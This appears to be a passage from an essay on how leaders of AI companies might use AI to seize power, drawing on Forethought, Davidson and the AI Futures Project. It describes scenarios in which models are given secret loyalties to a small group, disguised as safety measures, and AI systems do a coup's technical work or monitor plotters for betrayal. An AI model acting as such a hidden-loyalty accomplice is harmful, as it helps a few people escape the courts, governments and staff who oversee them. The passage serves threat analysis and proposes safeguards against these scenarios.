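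Davidson thinks there are few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies, and Zuckerberg's majority of the votes at Meta protects him from dismissal much as personalist rule protects a dictator. But a revolutionary ruler commands the army, whereas the head of an AI company is subject to courts, police and a government that he does not control. Davidson thinks the American government could gain a great deal of control over how companies use their AI if it tried. Weak constraints inside a company could help its leader prepare for a coup in secret, but he would still have to defeat the state.

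The counterpart to oil income would be money that a leader can spend without anyone's permission. Zuckerberg comes closest to having this, because of Meta's advertising income. Other AI leaders could also become independent of investors if their companies earned enough. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company automates its own work, then earns and raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive has the robots make an army of small drones. Until something like that happens, an AI company's income is easier to interrupt than an oil state's, because the company depends on outsiders for chips, electricity and the legal protection of its property, all of which a government can cut off.

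Founders can also stay in charge for a long time, as revolutionary leaders do. Zuckerberg has run his company since 2004. A long tenure gives a revolutionary more years in which to start disputes, but an AI leader's best opportunity to seize power might be brief. Davidson thinks the danger will be greatest when superhuman AI first appears. If the first such systems reliably refuse to help anyone seize power, they will also refuse to help build systems that would, and the opportunity may end. So it matters most who runs the leading companies when superhuman AI first appears, even if that person took over only a year earlier.

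### Staff as accomplices and objectors

Brookings' *Researchers United?* disputes the assumption that power over AI belongs overwhelmingly to the leaders of AI companies, and urges more attention to the researchers who build it. A chief executive usually cannot train a model without their help. Davidson thinks most employees would not want a few colleagues to gain complete control of the organization, and that news of a planned coup would get out if a company told its whole staff.

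Plotters have traditionally dealt with this problem by starting small. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that they take a series of steps together, each a little less legitimate than the last, until everyone has proved their commitment. In an AI company, a group might begin by not reporting an impressive new capability when the rules were unclear. It might then write the model's instructions so that the model ultimately obeyed the group, and describe this as a safety measure in case the model misbehaved.

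Employees who joined a company for its mission might support a leader's attempt to take control or resist it. Those who trusted the leader might accept a safety argument that more cynical colleagues would question, and might see a rival's victory as the greater danger. Those who cared more about the mission than the leader might be the first to object. Staff loyalty can also protect a leader from the people who are supposed to restrain him. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave. Employees who have doubts may also do nothing, because each step is small and their colleagues are carrying on as usual.

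An objector who resigns loses some influence. In the week that Pachocki wrote about the race, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving, Axios reported. Whatever his reasons, someone who leaves may speak more freely but can no longer see what the company is training, so Forethought wants legal protection and secure reporting channels for whistleblowers who still work at the companies.

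AI makes accomplices less necessary. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive never asks an engineer for help, because the request might be treason. An AI system does the technical work, and a few submissive employees give him the remaining access he needs, believing they are helping with a secret investigation into spies. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether one person or a small group would be more likely to succeed. A group has more access and leaves fewer outsiders to notice, but any member could betray the others. Wiblin suggested that AI might solve that problem too, if the plotters agreed to let it monitor their messages for signs of betrayal.

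People who believe in an AI leader's cause have a reason to object early that revolutionaries' comrades usually lacked. Guerrilla leaders still needed their fighters after victory, which gave the fighters some influence over the new government. Forethought points out that a ruler with loyal AI could replace all his human supporters, including his closest allies. Anyone who had helped him for the sake of the cause would then have no way to make him pursue it.

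Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and to alert people outside the company if anyone asks. Davidson would also like rival companies' systems to check each other for secret loyalties. But a leader who controlled the training could leave out these safeguards, so Forethought wants separate teams of people to oversee different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. This oversight would slow a company down, and staff will find it easier to insist on it while their leader still needs them.
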